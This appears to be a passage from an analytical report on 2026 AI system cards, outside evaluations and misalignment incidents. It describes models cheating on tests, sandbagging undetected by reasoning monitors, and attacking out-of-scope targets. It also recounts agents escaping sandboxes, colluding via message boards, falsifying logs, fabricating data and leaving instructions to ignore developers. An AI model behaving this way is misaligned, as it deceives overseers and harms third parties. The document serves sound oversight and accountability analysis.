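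### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside testers face the same choices about scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

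Sol often cheated, in some cases by extracting hidden answers instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
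| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if testers discard the four cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the same ten attempts could put the horizon below this length, above it or exactly on it.

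The largest figure, 270 hours, is also an extrapolation. No task in the test took a person close to that long, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring such long horizons. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how much work a model can do without cheating. It can mislead as a measure of danger, because the more a model cheats, the less capable it looks, even though breaking a test to get the answer shows some skill as well as a willingness to ignore rules. A developer that published only the 11.3-hour figure would be reporting METR's standard measure correctly, but readers wouldn't know that another defensible method gave a figure six times as high.

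METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the general trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This outside judgement therefore depended partly on the developer's own results.

### Models that know they are being tested

OpenAI's model Sol cheated and hid what it had done so clumsily that the company's monitoring caught it. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. But METR warned that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection.

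Astra came out ten weeks later and misbehaved much less. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model worked on extremely hard hacking problems and could also reach a tempting target it had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

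These results could mean that OpenAI's training worked, or that Astra was better at recognising tests. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models that had originally done the work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that written suspicions don't explain the improvement, but suspicions that Astra didn't write down still could.

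Astra voiced awareness of being tested more often in tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting Apollo used, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI printed this caveat in the card's alignment chapter, not beside its claim of better alignment at the top.

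The problem predates Astra. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 could both tell tests from real use when testers asked them to. The 2026 system cards suggest that newer models say unprompted that they may be in a test, and do so more often.

### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Developers try to work out what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. This works only if the text reflects the reasoning behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found signs that this text would be less dependable in Astra than in Sol.

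| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about the form or content of its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths problems without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor catches from the reasoning, when the model has orders to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

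The last row matters most for system cards. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When staff also told it to avoid detection, a monitor designed to catch this behaviour missed it almost every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A low test score is therefore weaker evidence that Astra lacks a dangerous ability.

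However, OpenAI found this by ordering the model to underperform, and has not reported Astra doing so unprompted. Monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning did far better in some settings. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the forbidden target, they caught every successful attack. They also caught every attempt to secretly solve a hard maths problem during other work, which suggests that Astra can't yet hide long chains of reasoning inside innocent text. But they caught almost none of the deliberate underperformance on the knowledge test, where a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

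Monitoring also affects the comparison of 34 flags with 73. OpenAI says the monitor in that comparison judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought. In a separate chapter of the card, the company reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating evidence. Readers have to combine the two chapters to see that some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because actions such as deleting data leave traces whatever the model writes.

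A monitor's good result can depend on how testers set up the test. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the choice of attacks can make the results misleading.

### When AI helps to grade and write the card

Other AI models did much of the grading behind these figures. GPT-5.4 Thinking checked Astra's reasoning for signs that it was tailoring its behavior to its graders, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how realistic the replayed tasks looked. OpenAI could hardly have done this grading without them, because people would have needed months to read more than 54,000 tasks twice.

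Automated graders make mistakes that look like findings. On two tests, the reasoning of the new model, Astra, seemed slightly easier to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI traced the differences mostly to graders that gave conflicting results or flagged innocent reasoning as suspicious, and it told readers that the improvement was not meaningful. OpenAI checked and discounted a favourable result in this case, but readers can't tell how many other results it examined as closely.

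Another worry is that models will also draft the cards. The risk may be greatest when they are only moderately good at it. Staff will rewrite a clumsy draft and might safely rely on an excellent one, but they may approve a fluent draft that omits an awkward caveat. This would worsen structural secrecy, because no person would have written the summary or have to remember what it left out.

A model that drafts a system card may also be describing tests of itself or of a closely related model, which is a conflict of interest with no good parallel in other industries. If its training has given it a bias or a blind spot, the draft could share it. A misaligned model might have a reason to make the evidence look better, and Astra's performance under orders suggests that staff might not notice.

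AI could also improve the cards, for instance by rerunning experiments or checking every sentence against the data. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and readers can't easily tell from the finished prose whether a person or a model wrote it. A developer could help by disclosing which passages a model drafted and naming the person who checked each conclusion against the original results.

### The UK institute's tests with safeguards off

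AISI usually tests hacking ability with the developer's filters switched off, to measure what the model itself can do. The results can contradict a claim about the model, especially if the developer also tested it without filters, but not a claim about the released product, which has the filters on.

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, with live internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers 25 to 28 July, found that the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused,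 and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The 9 runs in 43 are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this. One agent took most of the actions during a single long effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve within the rules. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. According to OpenAI, the instructions did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits.

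The closest figure in Anthropic's system cards is for the next version, Mythos 5.1, which got around controls in less than 0.01% of outputs during staff use. This doesn't conflict with AISI's finding, because Anthropic counted single outputs from everyday work, while AISI counted whole runs of a very hard hacking task. But anyone who took 0.01% as a general rate of the model overstepping its limits would badly underestimate the risk in difficult tasks.

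AISI then built a simulation of this situation and tested Astra in it before the model's release, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. AISI published these results on 28 September.

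AISI's results are hard to reconcile with one of the main claims in OpenAI's card, that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". The missing filters in AISI's test don't explain the conflict, because OpenAI also ran its own forbidden-target test without cyber safeguards. Sol did much worse than Astra in OpenAI's test, while AISI found the reverse.

Several explanations are possible. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone, but not the rest of the internet. It is also a better hacker than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would abandon, and AISI's figure counts only completed attacks. Astra may also have thought the attacks were harmless, because it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. OpenAI tested for several other kinds of overstepping, and Astra did better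 than Sol on most of them. The evidence supports the claim that Astra kept to its limits better than Sol in most of the situations OpenAI tested and worse in one that AISI tested, which is narrower than the claim in OpenAI's summary.

OpenAI did include AISI's unflattering findings in the card. It reported that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It also reported that Astra had sometimes asked for permission and gone ahead after getting only an automated reply. But OpenAI gave no figure for Sol on this test, so readers on release day could not see that the new model did worse than the old one. AISI may not have had the comparison by then. It was still running follow-up experiments, which may also be why its later figure of 29.2% is so much higher than 12%.

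AISI and OpenAI agree on hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test that AISI published on 1 December. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The result fits OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical, but it doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. The filters were off again, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

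### Covert tests of ordinary chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with their safeguards on. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked for help planning attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers did not know about the tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

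GAO tested four chatbots once each, randomly assigning two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got around the safeguards and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that GAO had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours without success. The investigators used common techniques rather than advanced ones, and upgraded to paid accounts on three of the services.

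GAO showed the results to experts, visited some of the suggested places and judged the plans "largely viable". The plans had flaws, including a date when the proposed venue had no event. The investigators had also filled some gaps using outside sources and their own experience.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests showed the products at only one point in time and were too few to support statistical conclusions or a ranking of the companies. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would have, and GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. Without one, the tests show that the safeguards failed, but not how much danger this added.

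By the time GAO released its report on 18 November, the companies had newer models. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that OpenAI gave Astra the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and that Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Old requests are also an easier test for a model than an investigator who changes tactics after each refusal.

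According to Brinsa, OpenAI judged that only 3 of the 325 responses, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Developers' safety tables often give the share of single responses that are acceptable, and ChatGPT did very well by that measure. But an attacker can keep trying. If each response has an independent 1% chance of falling short, the chance of getting at least one such response in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker might also assemble a plan from answers that each look harmless.

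OpenAI's Astra card does report some results for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in web pages and files. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Such estimates are more useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker than a refusal rate for single prompts.

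GAO's tests expose a gap in what system cards like Astra's cover. OpenAI's formal danger levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A conventional bombing falls outside these categories, so a model could help plan one without affecting the ratings at the front of its card. GAO's results don't contradict the Astra card, which covers a later model and in which OpenAI claims only that its extra filters make the safeguards "much more difficult" to get around.

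### Who lets the testers in

Most outside testers depend on the developer for access, and some need its consent to publish.

| Tester and model | Access | How the findings came out |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" one and the full reasoning | METR's own post, after OpenAI's approval |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days in total, with a near-final version and two days of visible reasoning | OpenAI's system card |
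| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Access before release, with cyber filters off | OpenAI's card, then AISI's own post 25 days later |
| GAO, four chatbots | Ordinary accounts, without the companies' knowledge | GAO's own report, with the companies' replies |

Governments have had to ask for early access too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two government bodies as voluntary. A developer that dislikes such a body's findings could give it less time with the next model or a less useful version of it.

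METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. METR published its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same terms.

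These terms matter even if a developer never uses its veto, because readers wouldn't necessarily hear about a report that a company had blocked.

Limited access also weakens the findings that testers do publish. Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitoring while using tools.

GAO avoided these restrictions by not asking for permission, but it could see only what any customer sees. Two of the companies deleted parts of the investators' chat histories the day after testing. GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, and more time with the public product would not have settled the question. METR thinks tests before release also can't show whether training is making models better behaved or only better at evading the monitors, because finding that out takes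 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

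## Incidents that tested earlier safety claims

Unlike tests before release, incidents can show how well a developer's safeguards work from day to day and how quickly staff notice failures. The dates involved also help to show whether a developer that understated a danger was mistaken or had withheld information.

### Reading an incident by its dates

For each incident, an investigator needs to establish four things:

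- when it happened;
- when the developer's staff knew about it, and which staff;
- what the developer's documents said at the time;
- when the developer told the people affected and the public.

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment on 1 March, and on 20 March the developer publishes a system card stating that no agent has ever done so. If an engineer noticed the escape on 10 March and reported it, this is a reporting gap. If nobody noticed until April, the developer's statement was honest but wrong, which is a knowledge gap. If the card had instead made no claim that the escape contradicts, and the developer had promptly made the escape public, there might be neither gap.

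The second date, when the developer knew, is the hardest to establish because "knew" can mean several things. A log may contain evidence that nobody has read, an engineer may have seen something odd without understanding it, or an executive may have read a full account. Developers also supply most dates of discovery, so the timeline depends partly on the company whose honesty is in question.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case can't be placed in either category unless it is known when the agent gained access, and what OpenAI's staff knew of it and when.

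Four other cases from 2026 have enough dates for at least a provisional answer.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Relevant documents | When others learned | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Some staff saw warning signs from late May; the company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Safety notes for GPT-5.6, which described misaligned behaviour | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Mainly a knowledge gap |
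| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Someone on OpenAI's network visited on 21 June; leaders reportedly knew for weeks before September | The same notes, then the Astra system card of 3 September | Researchers told the public on 4 September | A reporting gap about the incident |
| OpenAI agent uses an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May | The Astra system card of 3 September | The public on 16 September | Late report; gap unproven |
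| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | Later, on rereading transcripts | The Mythos 5 system card of June | The public on 30 July | A knowledge gap, on Anthropic's account |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got around these restrictions, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

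Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the site as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe, which suggests that the staff who got in touch didn't suspect their own models. A security alert on 19 July started an internal investigation at OpenAI, which connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) and about a day after discovering it.

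The trouble had started much earlier, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's own timeline includes these:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an internal software service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
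- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They shut it down and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
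- On 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" handling the incident on 5 July. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents using it in May. This closely resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because several people had seen part of the evidence but those who decided to restart the tests did not have all of it.

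Whether OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on which people at the company are meant. Its incident leaders underestimated the danger, so they didn't know its full extent. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show that anyone read the responders' 27 June findings and then approved a public statement that contradicted them.

OpenAI published two accounts of this failure on the same day. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which describes only a missed opportunity. In the shorter public post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admits a mistake by writing that they "should have".

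#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

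The company also had a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but while investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so success on the same transcripts is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the next incident.

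OpenAI also says that customers use its models with protections that the tests lacked. In an evaluation it built afterwards, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The attack is therefore weak evidence against a safety claim about ChatGPT, but strong evidence that OpenAI's own use of its models was more dangerous than its incident leaders realised.

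The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had published no system card that mentioned the model or claimed it was safe.

OpenAI's first public account of the breach may have given readers the wrong idea about one of the models involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company said in July that Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model were among those responsible. "Pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers, but the August report describes an internal prototype.

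According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also updated its July account to add that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that Astra was not involved. The August report supports the statement about Astra, but adds that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model in the Astra family regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The two models had different final training, so Astra need not behave the same way, but readers might still want to know about the related model, which the statement about Astra omits.

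### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at the company's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

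The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked their own success to help the others. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions. The researchers found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials.

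OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI's post describes agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying less to steal answers than to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the right answer, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI also describes this mistaken belief, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

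OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was useful for reconstructing the attack, but it left out agents that read the message board and took no part in it. After the researchers pointed out these limits, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

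Their access had other limits:

- They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems directly.
- Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.
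- METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope matters more than any of these limits for judging OpenAI's candour. OpenAI and the researchers settled on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and the events of May. The report is therefore good independent evidence about the agents, but it contains almost no such evidence about which employees knew what, or when, so readers still have only OpenAI's account of those dates.

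METR had earlier proposed a much broader inquiry. According to The Decoder, investigators would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, which could take weeks or months.

### The posts on a German wiki

The second case overlapped with the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack but became public very differently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, some of which mentioned OpenAI. They used the site to share answers to timed research tasks and methods for escaping their test environments.

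The first post appeared on 24 May. In June, a moderator noticed the traffic and began deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the posts stopped the next day.

These dates suggest that somebody at OpenAI had discovered the problem and ended it, but they don't prove it, because a visit from an office network doesn't identify the visitor or show what that person understood. The dates also don't show when executives found out. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept the matter hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. A company spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

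The researchers published their findings on 4 September. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to write up in "research publications such as systems cards". It also said it saw the wiki posts as more of the behaviour it had already described in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. The Hugging Face attack went through the usual process for security incidents because it had compromised two companies' security.

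This distinction makes some sense. If OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents sometimes acted without permission, another example might not have changed its internal assessment, and a document could match that assessment without mentioning the wiki. But thousands of posts on someone else's website are also evidence of how well the company contained its agents, and a general description of misaligned behaviour doesn't provide that evidence.

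The explanation also fits poorly with the dates. OpenAI said that it reported such findings in system cards, and it published one for Astra on 3 September. Two days later, it conceded that it had never made the wiki episode public. If Reuters is right about what the leadership knew, the company had enough time to include the incident in the Astra card but left it out. OpenAI could reply that the card was about Astra and that the posts revealed little about that model.

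The case therefore shows a reporting gap about an event, but not necessarily about the level of danger. Showing a gap about danger would require evidence that someone at OpenAI had privately concluded that the posts made its agents look more dangerous than its documents suggested. The Next Web's account of Reuters' report does not establish that.

OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider field had a standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out, however, that the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. This leaves open whether posts on a dormant wiki count as serious under the Code.

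### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published also ran on 15 systems. Anthropic found the intrusions later by rereading transcripts and attributed them to misconfigured tests.

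Anthropic had the evidence from the day each test ran, but says its staff recognised it only later. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, several employees saw warning signs while the agents were still active.

The system card for Mythos 5 came out in June, after the earliest of the tests and before the disclosure. If staff reread the transcripts after the card came out, it couldn't have included what they found. If they had found any of the intrusions earlier, the omission from the card would need an explanation. The date of the rereading therefore matters more for judging the card than the date of the intrusions.

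According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months after they happened. A developer may have taken months to discover an incident, waited months to disclose it, or both. Treating the whole delay as a failure to disclose would also penalise companies for searching their old records, since a developer that never rereads its transcripts will have no late discoveries to report.

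### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misalignment

On 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on particular cases. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Staff had often waited until they could combine several cases in one report or add them to the system card for a new model.

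The voluntary framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. The wiki posts seem to meet these criteria easily.

Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then examine what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

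| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying outsiders or a wider safety review | None |

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That track has no deadline, so the cases that matter most to outsiders are likely to go without one. OpenAI has a reason for this, since a hasty account of a complicated attack may be wrong or may expose an unfixed weakness. But it could set a deadline for a short first notice and publish the full report later, much as it did in July.

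The framework should make it easier to draw up timelines and establish when OpenAI knew of a problem, at least for the cases it chooses to publish. Each report is meant to describe what happened, what harm it caused and how staff discovered it, and OpenAI says it will publish even when it hasn't established the cause or found a remedy.

OpenAI's staff still decide which cases meet the criteria, and nobody outside the company sees the ones they reject. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. He wants legislators to expand those laws.

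### The first six reports

The reports describe behaviour during training or testing:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote stray instructions into 27 of the summaries that agents use to continue long tasks. One told the next agent to ignore messages from the developer.
- GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions in such summaries to conceal mistakes. In one example, it proposed inventing missing financial data and not telling the user unless asked.
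- An agent looking for earnings figures found an access key that someone had exposed online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had requested.
- An agent that had correctly answered a question about lakes uploaded its data to a public website so that it could cite them.
- Models in training used the internal software service as a message board.
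- Agents working together on a spreadsheet shared it through a public website, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Employees had already described the message board at a conference, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that the incident with the access key took place on 15 May and that staff discovered it ten days later. The one with the stray instructions took place on 18 July, and staff discovered it on 9 August. OpenAI therefore knew about the first for almost four months before reporting it, and about the second for more than five weeks. Either could have been included in the Astra card of 3 September. The delay is consistent with OpenAI's admission that it used to save cases up, but it would be a failure to report danger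 only if the card's conclusions conflicted with staff's own assessment of the incidents.

According to The Indian Express, the upload in the lake question incident happened in October 2025, eleven months before the report. But OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so staff may not have noticed this incident until the spring or later. The eleven-month gap may therefore overstate how long OpenAI took to report it.

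### Why published cases give no rate

Six reports are a tiny part of what developers are investigating. Mother Jones wrote in late September, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Most of the results were not public, and the incidents had caused no known tangible harm. Many occurred in internal safety tests designed to create the conditions for such behaviour.

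The larger number does not establish the true scale of the problem, nor do the six reports establish a cover-up. Calculating a rate requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and developers may run millions of tasks. A developer that looks for misbehaviour will also find more of it than one that doesn't.

OpenAI itself warns that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. The number of published cases depends on at least four things:

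published cases = tasks run × share with misbehaviour × share of those detected × share of those published

Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each run a million tasks. The first developer's models misbehave in 1,000 of them. Its monitors catch 60% of these cases, and it publishes 1% of what it catches, which makes six reports. The second developer's models misbehave in 20,000 tasks, but its monitors catch only 3% of these cases, so publishing 1% of what it catches also makes six reports.

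If the second developer then improved its monitors to catch 60%, it would publish 120 reports, and its models would appear to have become far more dangerous. Readers who punished it for this would give other developers a reason to keep their monitors weak.

People also count incidents in different ways. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if each participating agent counts separately. Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests would not give the chance that a single agent working alone would attack someone, because many of the 700 joined only after reading what other agents had written.

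One of the six reports gives something close to a proper rate. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or other misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training Astra. Both figures are shares of a known total, which makes them far more useful than a count of cases, and they suggest an eightfold improvement. But they include only what the monitor detected, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor reliably than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

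## What lawsuits, subpoenas and employees have brought out

Outsiders can try to see a developer's internal assessment without its consent by forcing it to hand over records or by finding an employee who will talk. State officials, campaigners and journalists tried both in 2026, mostly with OpenAI. Their efforts have produced many accusations but few records of what staff concluded about a particular model.

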